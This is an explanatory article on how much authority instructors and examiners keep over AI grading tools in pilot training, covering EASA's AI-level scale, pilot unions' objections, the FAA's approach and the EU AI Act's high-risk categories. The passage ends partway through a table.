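# Human authority over AI in safety-critical training and assessment

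## Who certifies competence, and where AI enters

In safety-critical work, such as flying an airliner, operating on a patient, driving a train or keeping watch on a ship's bridge, one person's mistake can kill others. Nearly every country requires a licence or certificate for such work, and a legally authorised person must first judge the holder competent. AI systems have begun to supply material for that judgement. Some score how a trainee flew a manoeuvre, others pick out moments to discuss afterwards, and a few propose the grade. Human authority over AI in training and assessment concerns who decides when the software and the assessor disagree, and whether the assessor has authority in practice or only formally.

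### From flight school to licence

Airline pilots are the clearest case, because their rules are public and very detailed. In the European Union, *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1178/2011* (2011), which the Commission amended again in April 2026, covers pilots' licences, the organisations that train them, and the people who teach and assess them. A trainee enrols at an approved training organisation, which is a school or airline department that the regulator has approved to train pilots. An instructor, who is qualified to train others and judge their progress, takes the trainee through the course. An examiner, whom the regulator authorises to conduct the tests required for a licence, then decides whether the trainee has reached the standard. The regulator is a national body, such as the Dutch transport inspectorate (ILT) or Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), whose rules still closely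 follow the EU's.

To fly a particular airliner, a pilot needs both a licence and a type rating, which is a permission tied to one model of aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *FCL.700 Circumstances in which class or type ratings are required* sets out how to get one. The pilot completes a course, passes a written examination of at least 100 multiple-choice questions if the aircraft needs two pilots, and passes a skill test within six months of starting the course. The rating normally lasts one year, and the pilot must pass a proficiency check to keep it. Airlines also run their own checks. Under the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *ORO.FC.230 Recurrent training and checking*, these are valid for only six months, so even a British captain with twenty years' experience flies for an assessor about twice a year.

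The rules also partly separate teaching from testing. EASA's *FCL.1000 Examiner certificates* bars examiners from testing applicants for a new licence or rating if they gave them more than a quarter of the required flight instruction, and from testing anyone if they feel their objectivity may be affected. An examiner's certificate lasts three years. To extend it, the examiner must have conducted at least six tests, one of them observed by an inspector or senior examiner, and taken a refresher course. After each test, the examiner signs a report, records the reasons for any failed item, sends copies to the regulator and tells a pilot who failed about the right of appeal. Britain's regulator, the CAA, monitors all this against its *Policy and Guidance for Examiners*.

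A British surgeon is certified in similar stages. Senior surgeons sign off operations during training, the royal colleges run the final examination, and the General Medical Council enters the surgeon on its specialist register and renews the licence to practise every five years. A train driver in the EU needs a licence from the national safety authority and a certificate from the employing railway for particular lines and trains, and must pass periodic checks to keep them.

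### What a grade is worth

People grade pilots along this chain for two purposes. A formative assessment guides further learning. For example, an instructor marks a landing as weak so that the next session can cover landings. A summative assessment records whether someone has met a standard. It is a critical assessment if its result can determine whether someone gains, keeps or loses permission to do the work, or has that permission restricted. The skill test and the proficiency check are both critical assessments.

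Airlines often blur the line between training and assessment. Halldale's *The Instructor Is the Constraint* (2026), a trade publisher's account of a meeting of training managers in Bangkok, describes an airline where a low grade on the first day of recurrent training bars a pilot from becoming an instructor later. Pilots there memorise the programme. Managers at the meeting said that "if there is always a consequence, it is not training ..."

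Pilot grading has also shifted from tasks to competencies. In task-based training, the instructor ticks off a list of manoeuvres as the pilot completes them. In competency-based training, the instructor uses observable behaviours to grade abilities that carry over from one task to the next, such as manual flying, communication and decision-making. Airlines often apply this approach to qualified pilots as evidence-based training, which takes its scenarios from accident and flight data, and EASA accepts a completed assessment of that kind in place of the proficiency check. The usual argument for the change is that people now cause most accidents. Boeing's *Elevate Your Pilot Training with CBTA EBT*, a sales brochure, puts the human share at 80% in recent years, against 20% in the early 1900s. Those figures are very round, but few people in the industry would dispute that the share has risen.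 The change complicates the use of AI in assessment because simulators routinely record airspeed but do not record good judgement.

A grade is reliable if another grader, or the same grader on another day, would give it to the same performance. It is valid if it measures what people take it to measure, which here is whether the pilot can fly the aircraft safely. Trainers call agreement between instructors concordance, and it is sometimes low. A participant in Bangkok told Halldale's meeting about an exercise in which 85 instructors at one large organisation graded a single event and gave grades from two to five. This is a second-hand anecdote, and the range doesn't show how many instructors gave the highest and lowest grades. On the five-point scale common in European airlines, only a one is a fail, so if the organisation used that scale, all 85 would have passed the pilot. Their disagreement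 about how good the pilot was matters a good deal for training but less for the licence.

High agreement alone proves little. Managers at the same meeting complained about instructors who mark everyone a three and write nothing down, which makes their grades consistent but uninformative. Another participant held that a failure rate of 0.002%, or one pilot in 50,000, is a sign that the programme isn't working, rather than that its pilots are excellent. Software trained on past grades also learns from grades like these.

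### What the software does now

AI products now exist for most stages of training and assessment, some closer than others to the decision on whether a trainee is competent. Tutoring products are the furthest from that decision. In January, simFlight's *SimInstructorAI für MSFS veröffentlicht* (2026) announced the release of SimInstructorAI, which reads altitude, speed and phase of flight live from a home flight simulator and answers the user's spoken questions. Its customers are hobbyists, so a wrong answer doesn't affect anyone's licence. FlighTraq, which GalaxyDesigns offers to flight instructors, is closer to real training. It writes individual lessons for each student from courses the instructor uploads.

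AI is also changing how questions are written. Halldale's *AI Scenarios Replace Multiple-Choice in Safety Training* reports that Vector Solutions is launching AI-powered scenarios that learners answer in their own words. The 100 multiple-choice questions of the type rating can be marked against a key, but a person or a machine has to judge a free answer, so a tool that changes the form of the question also creates a new place for a machine to grade.

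Several products turn speech from a training session into text and summaries for the debrief, when the instructor and pilot review the session. The start-up Navi AI combines cockpit audio with aircraft data, weather and the lesson plan to produce a structured summary after each flight. According to AVweb's *NAVI AI Launches Pilot Training Platform*, schools including Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University are introducing it, and the company trained its model on more than 100,000 hours of flight data. Navi AI presents the tool as support for instructors, which is fair, but the tool also selects the key moments, and an instructor short of time may never look at the others.

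Simvidence, a platform still in development in September 2026, tracks a pilot's gaze, head movement, facial movement and voice tone. It detects departures from the pilot's own baseline, such as a stare fixed on one instrument after a surprise, and marks them on the recording for the debrief. It does not grade the pilot. In Halldale's *AI Makes the Invisible More Visible in Simulator Training*, Krisztian Makai, who heads one of the firms behind the platform, explains that the instructor starts forming a picture of the pilot at the briefing and may revise it during the debrief, while the software has access only to the simulator session. Adding sensors to the cockpit would not resolve this concern about the validity of a grade.

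Other developers do want a score. For years engineers wrote scoring rules by hand for each manoeuvre and each aircraft, which took too long to cover a full syllabus. *Creating a Scalable Virtual Flight Instructor Using Large Language Models* (Sullivan, Tauzer and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype at the defence company Lockheed Martin that uses language models instead. It takes the raw recording of a flight and the name of the manoeuvre. One AI agent picks the relevant manuals, a second selects the recorded variables that matter, and a third grades the flight against the manuals. The attraction is that nobody has to supply example flights or write rules.

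A simulator outputs hundreds of variables about thirty times a second, far more than the models could take in, so the prototype reads one sample every two seconds, or roughly one row in sixty. Sullivan and colleagues tested it on manoeuvres in a light Cessna, but in an airliner that has just lost an engine, a good deal can happen between two samples. They also built a helper to do basic arithmetic for the models, and in the paper's printed example it gives a maximum speed of 108 knots for a series that contains 111. That may be only a slip in the illustration, but an instructor who saw just the score would have no way of noticing it. The models date from 2024 and newer ones can read much more, but someone still has to decide which data the grader receives.

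Professional Pilot reports that the simulator maker CAE has built its Rise system on more than 80,000 training sessions. In the Netherlands, the flight school EPST is trying out AI scoring before training begins. Candidates fly a set pattern in a simulator while distractions increase, and the system compares hundreds of their actions with international competency standards. In *Pilotenselectie verandert drastisch in Nederland* (Up in the Sky, 2026), the school's director says he wants to remove unconscious bias, since a computer judges every candidate in the same way. That would make the scoring reliable, but the system could still misjudge every candidate in the same way. For someone who never gets into flight school, the result is as final as a failed test, although no examiner is involved yet.

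In the last step, AI proposes the grade itself. Astrom Training Solutions showed its GUN Model at a European training conference in November 2026. Instructors enter observations and comments, and the AI links them to competencies and suggests a grade. The instructor then reviews, revises and confirms the grade, and the system keeps both the original suggestion and the change. According to Halldale's *EATS News*, the forms cover simulator checks as well as training sessions, which brings AI suggestions close to critical assessment. Astrom is also adding an exercise in which instructors independently score the same videos and compare results, a sensible response to the spread among the 85 instructors.

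### A disagreement in the simulator

A first officer is in a full flight simulator for the yearly proficiency check when one engine fails just after the wheels leave the runway. The aircraft is past V1, the speed beyond which the crew can no longer count on stopping on the runway, but has not reached V2, the speed at which it can climb away safely on the remaining engine. Every airline pilot does this exercise. The Dutch form, ILT's *Flight Test Schedule ATPL(A) MPL MPA HPA Skill Test or Proficiency Check*, lists it as mandatory and simulator-only, and the examiner initials it. CAA's *Form SRG1158* (2024) has the same item, with separate parts of the page for the instructor to record training and the examiner to record the test. In this example, the instructor also holds an examiner's certificate.

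The simulated aircraft swings, and its heading leaves the permitted tolerance for a few seconds. Software that reads the simulator's data proposes a fail. The instructor judges it a pass, because the first officer corrected smoothly in the gusting crosswind the instructor had set, kept climbing, and called for the right actions in the right order.

The rules give some support to both verdicts. Under EASA's guidance, a pilot fails for exceeding the tolerances, but only after the examiner has made due allowance for turbulence or air traffic control instructions, and the pilot should not have to sacrifice smooth flight to stay within them. How much to allow for a gust is a matter of judgement. The software may have caught a real lapse, since instructors can miss errors while writing notes and can be biased towards people they like. The case combines scoring from data with proposing a grade,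 two functions that Lockheed Martin and Astrom built separately, and combining them would not take much work.

EASA defines authority as the ability to make a decision without another party's approval, and it grades AI systems by how they share authority with their users. Suppose an AI system proposes a fail and the instructor enters a pass. The instructor has authority if the pass stands once entered. If the proposed fail stays on file until a manager agrees to remove it, the instructor has lost some authority, despite holding the same certificate.

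Responsibility is the duty to answer for a decision and its results. An examiner who signs the report takes on this responsibility, even if they had little real authority over the decision. For example, an instructor may have only a minute before the next crew arrives and a screen that shows a fail without reasons.

Human oversight means the arrangements that let a person understand, monitor, disregard, override or stop an AI system. Overriding means cancelling the system's output or replacing it with a human decision. In a simulator, these arrangements might be a plot of the heading against time, the tolerance that the software applied, and a field for entering a different grade. An instructor can have all of these and still defer to the software.

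European heads of training, the managers who run pilot training at airlines and schools, want AI to support instructors and evaluators in cases like this one, with humans keeping authority over critical assessments. Halldale's *Heads of Training Push for AI Oversight; EASA Sets Out Its Response* describes EASA's proposed framework as reassuring on this point, because responsibility stays at all times with the end user, the person who works with the system's output. But the heads of training asked for authority, and an instructor can be responsible for an assessment without having authority over it. Whether the first officer flies next week depends on whether the rules protect the instructor's authority or only assign responsibility, and on how the instructor responds to the "fail" result.

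## Classifying AI by the authority it holds in aviation

EASA published the settled version of its authority scale in March 2024, in Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Most of the paper's worked examples concern aircraft and air traffic control, but its scope includes training, so the scale also covers the software that proposed a fail in the simulator check. Small details of the product, such as whether a grade takes effect before or after the instructor confirms it, can move it up a level.

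### Four functions and six levels

The scale starts from a model that the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and colleagues published in 2000. They named four functions that a machine can take over, which correspond to the stages in which people process information. Information acquisition means sensing and registering data, and information analysis means drawing conclusions from the data. Decision-making means selecting among alternatives, and action implementation means carrying out the choice. In the simulator check, the software acquires information when it reads the heading, and analyses it when it works out that the heading left the tolerance. If the software also chooses to fail the pilot, it makes the decision, and if it enters the fail in the pilot's record, it implements the action.

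A European research project called HARVIS later separated automation that supports a person in one of these functions from automation that performs the function itself. EASA kept that distinction. Where the machine performs the function, EASA also asks what the end user can still do about it, and uses four terms for the answer:

- Directed: the end user can monitor the system's tasks, cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. This is full authority.
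- Supervised: the end user can monitor the tasks and intervene in every action, but the system takes some decisions and carries out some actions fairly independently. This is partial authority.
- Safeguarded: the end user oversees the system and can override selected decisions and actions when safety or security requires it, usually after an alert. This is limited authority.
- Non-supervised: no end user takes part, so nobody can override anything.

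Putting the functions and these terms together gives six levels.

| AI level | What the system does | Authority of the end user | EASA's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | Supports acquiring or analysing information | Full | Sorting incoming information, or predicting from it |
| 1B, human assistance | Supports decision-making | Full | Suggesting a radio frequency that the pilot accepts or amends |
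| 2A, human-AI cooperation | Takes directed decisions and acts automatically | Full | Continuing an automatic landing unless the pilot goes around |
| 2B, human-AI collaboration | Takes supervised decisions and acts on them | Partial | A virtual co-pilot that shares tasks with a single pilot |
| 3A, safeguarded advanced automation | Decides and acts, with a person on call | Limited, upon alerting | A drone fleet whose operator ends one flight after an alert |
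| 3B, non-supervised advanced automation | Decides and acts alone | Not applicable | None |

People hold full authority at three of the six levels, including 2A, where the machine already decides and acts. EASA reasons that a person who can see and cancel every decision has given up no authority. At 2A, the designers fix the division of tasks in advance, whereas at 2B the person and the system work towards a shared goal and can redistribute tasks as they go. In one of the paper's illustrations of 2B, the AI controls the speed while the pilot controls the aircraft's attitude and trim and leaves the throttles alone.

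### Rules for borderline cases

Products usually perform several tasks, so EASA asks developers to classify the whole system by the high-level tasks it shares with its users, such as assessing a manoeuvre, and warns against splitting it into small internal functions. Software runs many automatic steps that no user needs to supervise, and counting them would make the level too high. If several levels apply, the highest one counts. Developers in doubt should assume the higher level.

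The AI level is also fixed. It reflects the most that the system can do and, unlike cockpit automation, does not change from one phase of flight to the next. If an airline buys a grading product that can enter grades automatically and switches that feature off, then on a plain reading of the rule the product keeps the level of its most powerful feature, even in sessions where instructors use only the replay. Vendors who sell one product with many settings may find that harsh, but it means regulators don't have to find out which settings were active on the day of a disputed check.

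The boundary between Levels 1B and 2A is unclear. EASA's description of Level 1B leaves the action to the end user alone, but a note beneath it allows automatic action at Level 1 and treats it as irrelevant to the level. The description of Level 2A includes systems that carry out a decision the end user has made. A product that fills in the form after the instructor has chosen a grade could therefore fit either level. The rule on doubt would put it at 2A, which seems too strict for filling in a form.

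Issue 02 assigns AI levels only to systems with a machine-learning component. A conventional program that compares the heading with a tolerance, using rules an engineer wrote by hand, has no level, even if it fails the first officer without human approval, which would affect them just as a fail from a machine-learning system would.

### Level and criticality

Two systems at the same AI level can need very different amounts of evidence. Software that suggests a radio frequency and software that suggests which engine to shut down might both be at 1B, but a mistake about the engine could destroy the aircraft. Engineers express this difference as an assurance level, which determines how rigorously they must build and test a system. For aircraft equipment, the levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where the effects would be minor, with E for no safety effect. Air traffic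 systems use separate scales.

EASA uses the AI level and the assurance level together to decide which of its objectives apply and how thoroughly developers must meet them. At every level, developers must describe the application fully and assess its safety, security and ethics. Other requirements, such as evidence about the training data, explanations for users and the design of work shared between people and AI, vary with the two levels.

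At first, EASA will accept supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, only where the AI component is below assurance levels A and B. For air traffic systems, it excludes levels 1 and 2 on one scale and levels 1 to 3 on another. Unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data, may go no higher than level D or its air traffic equivalents. EASA set these limits because in-service experience is limited and there are not yet accepted ways to meet some of the hardest objectives, such as bounding how a model will perform on data it has never seen. Developers also may not assign a lower assurance level to a part within the AI component. EASA intends to revisit these limits as experience grows.

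A simulator check is hard to place on this second scale. A wrong pass puts an unready pilot into an aircraft, perhaps weeks later, next to a captain who may not catch the mistake. Assurance levels for equipment weren't designed for such indirect harm, and Issue 02 lists training among the domains that have no guidance on initial safety assessment. EASA plans to develop an AI-specific risk assessment for these domains through rulemaking. A vendor of grading software can therefore use Issue 02 to work out the software's AI level, but not its criticality.

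### The texts and their legal force

Issue 02 is guidance, which EASA describes as a first set of objectives that may change. It has still gained some force in aircraft certification through special conditions, which are requirements that a regulator sets for a particular project when existing rules don't cover a new feature. EASA was already applying its concept papers to projects this way by the time of its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023). The special condition in EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* requires the applicant to demonstrate compliance with each applicable objective in the concept paper's main chapter. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who all work for manufacturers that seek these approvals, class such conditions as soft law in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Flight-school grading software doesn't go through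 aircraft certification, so these special conditions don't apply to it.

On 10 November 2025, EASA published draft rules for trustworthy AI as a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, which is open to public comment (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). The notice contains detailed specifications, acceptable means of compliance and guidance. EASA drafted it in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It will apply first to the aviation domains named in Article 108 of the Act, with others to follow. When EASA described the draft Act in its 2023 roadmap, those domains were airworthiness, air traffic management and unmanned aircraft, and did not include pilot training.

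Training organisations still have reason to read the draft. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* (2026) reports that it explicitly lists them and the operators of training simulators among the affected parties. EASA's terms of reference for the whole rulemaking task also include the regulation on pilot licensing. The group that helped to draft the text included Amazon, Boeing, Thales, the American regulator and CAE, which sells a training system with grading, Rise, that the specifications may one day cover.

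The draft covers Levels 1 and 2. It doesn't amend the existing rules for each sector, and a second notice is meant to connect it to them. Until that happens, no provision on pilot checks will depend on the AI level of the software in the simulator. Halldale expected the second notice in 2026. When EASA (2026) briefed the heads of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in Kuala Lumpur in September, it listed only the first notice among its recent work.

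Proposed Issue 03, the newest version of the concept paper, appeared on 3 June 2026. EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August and described it as the last concept paper planned under the current roadmap. In early December the EASA consultation page still listed it as a proposed issue, so Issue 02 remains the settled version. Proposed Issue 03 adds a Level 0 for systems that gather and analyse information with no direct user and no link to a decision. In training, this might be a program that sorts a year of simulator recordings overnight. The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) explains that Level 0 differs from Level 1 only in whether an end user deals with the system directly.

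Issue 03 also covers Level 3, which Issue 02 defined but gave no guidance for. According to the same post, it provides for two forms of oversight at that level. In remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent technical system does the monitoring that a person would otherwise do. For a pilot's check, delegated oversight would mean one program grading the pilot and another checking the grade. EASA hasn't proposed anything like this for licensing, and the idea comes from a paper about operations such as autonomous flight.

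The blog also describes a proposed "net safety benefit", which could lower the required assurance level by one step for a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall, though never where a failure could be catastrophic. Issue 02 covers only models that stay frozen after approval, and it postponed large language models. Proposed Issue 03 would allow them under strict limits on criticality, which matters for graders like the Lockheed Martin prototype.

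### Five versions of the simulator check

Issue 02's rules are specific enough to classify software that grades the engine failure after V1, although the document has no worked example for grading software. Suppose a vendor sells this software in five versions.

The simplest example is an annotated replay, which plots the heading against the tolerance and marks the seconds when the aircraft was outside it. The instructor interprets the excursion and decides the grade, so the replay is Level 1A support for analysis and the instructor has full authority. The replay can still influence the instructor's judgement a little, because the marks draw attention to the heading and the plot may not show the gust that explains the excursion.

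The next version displays "fail" and waits for the instructor to confirm or change it. This matches EASA's radio-frequency example almost exactly, because the person in that example also accepts or amends a single suggestion, so the product is at 1B. By the same reasoning, Astrom's GUN Model, in which the instructor reviews and confirms a suggested grade, would also be at 1B.

If the software enters the fail itself and the instructor has until the end of the session to change it, the level rises to 2A. On the screen this may look much like the proposed grade, but the fail stands if the instructor does nothing, so the software has decided and acted. The instructor keeps full authority on EASA's terms as long as they can see every grade and cancel any of them.

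EASA calls the ability to intervene in every decision or action "a strong prerequisite" for Level 2, and an instructor who needs a manager's agreement to remove the fail doesn't have that ability. The software would then belong at Level 3, whatever level the vendor advertised. EASA's definition of authority does leave a gap that a vendor could point to, because it covers only freedom from the approval of the other member of the human-AI team, and a manager isn't part of that team. But the scale is meant to detect cases like this one, where the machine's verdict stands even though the instructor disagrees.

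In a fourth version, the software grades flight path control from the data, and the instructor grades communication and decision-making. They also swap tasks during the session. For example, the software takes over the checklist items when the instructor is busy playing the air traffic controller. The software makes some decisions relatively independently, but the instructor can still step in, so this version is 2B, with partial authority. A division of tasks that the airline had fixed beforehand would fit 2A better.

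The last version passes every pilot whose data stay within the tolerances and alerts an instructor to the others. It is 3A because the instructor has authority only after an alert. With no instructor on call, it would be 3B. The first officer in the example would fare quite well under this version, because the heading left the tolerance, so an instructor would look at the case and might notice the gust. The risk is with pilots whose cases nobody looks at, such as one who held the heading perfectly but ignored a colleague's warning.

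These levels describe who may decide but say little about how well placed that person is to do so. The hurried instructor with an unexplained fail on the screen has full authority at 1B. EASA addresses whether people are well placed to decide separately, through its human factors objectives. One of these is operational explainability, which means giving end users information that lets them understand an output when they use it. In its 2026 paper for the Kuala Lumpur conference, EASA acknowledged that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and suggested that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic.

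### Whose authority counts

All five classifications assume that the instructor is the end user. The first officer has the most at stake but can't override the software in any of the versions. If the first officer were the end user, the end user would have no authority under the proposed grade, instead of full authority.

EASA identifies end users by their interaction with the system, and the developer has to list everyone who is meant to interact with it, with their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise. The instructor reads the proposed grade and responds to it. The first officer supplies the data and receives the result, which makes the first officer the subject of the system and, on the ordinary reading, not its user. There is a good practical argument for this reading. A pilot can't override a human examiner either, so treating the candidate as the end user would put every grading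 tool at Level 3, including one that an examiner checks line by line, and the scale could not distinguish careful products from careless ones.

This reading is harder to defend as the instructor becomes less involved. During a debrief, the instructor and trainee may both look at the annotated replay, and a developer could reasonably list both as end users with different roles. But if an airline gives pilots a practice system that marks each exercise and chooses the next one with no instructor present, the trainee is the only person who interacts with it, and can't change the mark. EASA currently separates 3A from 3B by whether an end user is in the loop, and doesn't provide for an end user who is present but has no authority over the system. The rule on doubt would make the system 3B.

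The scale measures how much authority the machine and the professional each hold. It does not directly protect the person being assessed, even at Level 1A. That protection has to come from elsewhere, such as a right of appeal or a law that regulates AI according to its purpose, as the EU AI Act does.

### What EASA has written about training

EASA has published very little on AI that assesses pilots. In defining its scope, Issue 02 describes training systems as those used for "monitoring the training efficiency" or for supporting an organisation's management system. Grading how one pilot handles an engine failure is arguably neither. Yet Issue 02 includes "Assessment of training performance" among its use cases, and *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, the agency's representative in Southeast Asia, lists it as a concrete application alongside runway detection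 and air traffic conflict resolution.

The use case has a heading but no text. It shares a page with entries for detecting debris on runways and for bird radar, while a visual landing system gets fourteen pages. EASA's announcement of Proposed Issue 03 lists new AI techniques and Level 3 among the additions but does not mention training. For the Kuala Lumpur conference, the agency named aircraft, air traffic, drones, maintenance and safety data as fields in which aviation is already exploring AI, but not pilot assessment. The blog's account of the new paper, which covers its opening chapters, does not mention pilot assessment either. There is no sign yet that Issue 03 fills in the use case.

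Issue 02 gives advice that training organisations can use now. EASA asks for a period of overlap when an organisation adopts an AI system, to validate that the system performs safely and appropriately. For a grading tool, the organisation could have instructors grade as before, without seeing the proposed grades, and compare the two afterwards. But if 85 instructors can give the same event four different grades, a tool that agrees with the average instructor may not be grading accurately, and one that disagrees may be right. A better comparison would use sessions that several experienced examiners had graded independently and then discussed.

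EASA also expects organisations to monitor the system after its introduction, including for "negative training", the industry's term for training that teaches the wrong thing. For example, pilots who learn that the software penalises heading deviations may start to correct their heading with sharp control inputs, even though examiners are advised to value smooth flying.

In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at FTE Jerez, advises flight schools that want to start using AI to concentrate on Level 1 until EASA is ready to approve more. He says EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035. That date is doubtful, because *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (Weitering, 2024) reports that EASA's own timeline has human-AI teaming, which is Level 2, arriving this decade. Mitchell's advice is still sound for a school that can choose between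 a product that proposes grades and one that enters them, at least until the second notice shows what each level will require.

### When a tool needs no qualification

In its conference paper of September 2026, EASA set out a second approach, which covers AI tools used by approved organisations and depends on how far people rely on them. Qualification means formally showing that a tool works well enough for its users to depend on its output. EASA considers that a tool "may not require qualification" if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without such a check, the organisation should have the tool qualified to a degree that matches the risk. Waller's slides show work on AI-based tools as separate from the rulemaking on AI trustworthiness, so the details may arrive separately.

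An airline's training department works within an approved organisation, and grading a check is safety-related, so the principle plausibly covers the simulator software. It would sort the five versions differently from the AI levels. At level 1B, where the software proposes a grade, an instructor who watches the whole manoeuvre and settles on a grade before opening the proposal has verified it independently, and the tool might need no qualification. A colleague at the same airline, using the same product at the same level, who was typing notes when the heading drifted and accepts the proposed fail because the plot looks convincing, has relied on the tool.

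This suits assessment better than the levels do, because it depends on what the instructor does. Airlines buy such tools partly to save instructors work, but the work saved is often the checking that would exempt the tool. A department that claimed the exemption would need more than a signature at the end of the session to show that its instructors form their own view first. It could, for example, have the software withhold its proposal until the instructor has entered a grade.

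### The pilots' objection to shared authority

Pilots' unions think EASA's scale already concedes too much. The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots' unions in Europe, told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers and that it would caution against any framework that could be read as granting AI systems operational authority, "even limited", in safety-critical settings. In a joint position paper, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, ECA and the international pilots' federation, IFALPA, argue that an AI system should offer options, never a fixed outcome, and show how it selected them and how confident it is in each. The pilot should choose an option, or none, and initiate any action.

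This puts the line between 1B and 2A on EASA's scale. An automatic landing that continues unless the pilot intervenes would be on the wrong side of that line if an AI made the decision. Even some 1B products would have difficulty qualifying, because a single suggested answer that the user can accept or amend looks rather like a fixed outcome.

ECA and IFALPA base their argument mainly on liability. They argue that if a pilot and an AI system share a decision, it may be unclear who answers for it, and people may start acting to shift blame instead of choosing the best outcome. An instructor could do the same when an AI system proposes a fail. Accepting the fail is easy to defend if the pilot complains, while overruling it leaves the instructor open to blame if the pilot later has an accident. The unions also hold that anyone who remains accountable must keep a matching degree of control, understanding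 and authority.

EASA holds that a Level 2 system has only partial authority, under the end user's full oversight. The end user can intervene in every action and remains accountable, so EASA considers the present rules on accountability unaffected at Levels 1 and 2. It expects to have to rethink them only at Level 3, where the system receives full authority. The agency told Halldale that it classifies systems by authority to scale the safeguards. Low-risk uses can advance faster, critical ones face stronger oversight, and EASA sets limits from the start, including the cap on criticality and a ban on models that keep learning in service.

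The unions are more convincing than EASA at 2B. EASA's table gives the end user partial authority at that level, while its text holds the user accountable for the operation. Being able to intervene is a weak substitute for full authority if the system moves faster than the user can follow. The unions' position is less convincing at 2A. They ask that an AI system have the same authority as any normal aircraft system, and autopilots have long carried out actions by themselves after a pilot engages them. Their point about opaque systems is a stronger reason to treat AI differently, because a pilot can learn exactly what a conventional autopilot will do but may not be able to learn that about a trained model.

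The unions are more relaxed about AI in training than in flying. ECA and IFALPA accept that AI tools can help capture, analyse and even grade performance, provided that both trainees and instructors can interpret the evaluations, developers reduce bias and protect the data, and everyone involved learns to use the tools while keeping human oversight. Including trainees goes further than EASA's definition of the end user requires. It would oblige a vendor to make the reason for a fail clear to the first officer being assessed, who doesn't operate the tool but may want to appeal.

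### The American approach

EASA wrote definitions and levels before approving anything. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) instead set out principles in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* and left the detail to be worked out in actual projects. These principles include using existing regulation as far as possible, proceeding incrementally and avoiding personification of AI (FAA, 2024). Weitering notes that the roadmap gives no dates.

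Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early case in which Collins Aerospace, where one of them works, proposed a small neural network that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. The company deliberately chose an unimportant function, which only advises and has assurance level D. Collins and the FAA then agreed on the evidence that would show compliance and recorded it in an issue paper, which the FAA uses to settle new questions in a particular project. The function would be at level 1B on EASA's scale. The FAA agreed on a method without having to name a level, but another applicant with a different function may have to negotiate afresh. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report published by the US government, still finds uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

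The FAA's warning against personifying AI is its sharpest difference from EASA, which writes of human-AI teams whose members share authority. The FAA wants to treat a machine as a machine and hold the people who design and develop the system accountable. If a fail proposed in the simulator check turned out to be wrong, the FAA's approach would direct attention to the vendor, whereas EASA's would direct it first to the instructor who confirmed the fail. An airline could reasonably want to examine both, since the vendor chose the tolerance and the sampling rate, and only the instructor knew about the gust.

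## Classifying AI by its purpose: the EU AI Act

The EU's general law on AI, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 or the AI Act, has been in force since August 2024. It covers AI in every sector and sorts systems by the harm they could do. It bans a few practices. It allows a larger group, high-risk AI systems, but imposes duties on data, records, transparency and human oversight. Whether a grading tool belongs to that group depends on what its maker sells it for, so a tool can be high-risk even if an examiner checks every grade it proposes.

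Most of the duties fall on the provider, generally the company that develops the system, and the rest on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. In the simulator check, the software vendor is the provider and the airline is the deployer. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a deployer can also become a provider by using a general-purpose AI tool for a high-risk purpose. For example, a flight school that pasted flight data into a chatbot and asked for grades would take on a provider's duties.

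### Products and uses

A system can become high-risk under Article 6 in two ways. The first, in Article 6(1), covers products regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and the product must also pass an assessment by an independent body.

A safety component is a part whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) use gas heating as an example. Software that makes combustion more efficient has no safety purpose, but it is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide. Software that just schedules the heating is not a safety component, because its failure would only leave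 the household cold or with a higher bill.

Article 6(2) concerns uses, which Annex III lists under eight headings, including law enforcement, education and vocational training, and employment. The list is complete, and the Commission can change it only through a formal legal act. The Commission explains in *Education and vocational training*, a set of examples on its AI Act help site, that AI in this field can determine the course of a person's education and career. The education entries therefore exist mainly to protect the person being graded, whom EASA's scale leaves out.

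### Flight schools and airlines under Annex III

Six entries bear on pilots. The cases in the right-hand column apply the Act's wording to pilot training.

| Annex III entry | What the AI system does | A case in pilot training |
|---|---|---|
| 3(a) | Determines admission, or assigns people to institutions | Scoring candidates in a simulator before a school accepts them |
| 3(b) | Evaluates learning outcomes, including to steer learning | Proposing a trainee's grade for an engine failure |
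| 3(c) | Assesses the level of education a person will receive or can reach | Deciding whether an experienced pilot may take a shortened course |
| 3(d) | Detects prohibited behaviour during tests | Watching for cheating in the written examination |
| 4(a) | Recruits or selects people for work | Ranking applicants for an airline's first officer posts |
| 4(b) | Affects the terms or ending of a working relationship, or monitors and evaluates workers | Scoring an airline's pilots in their recurrent checks |

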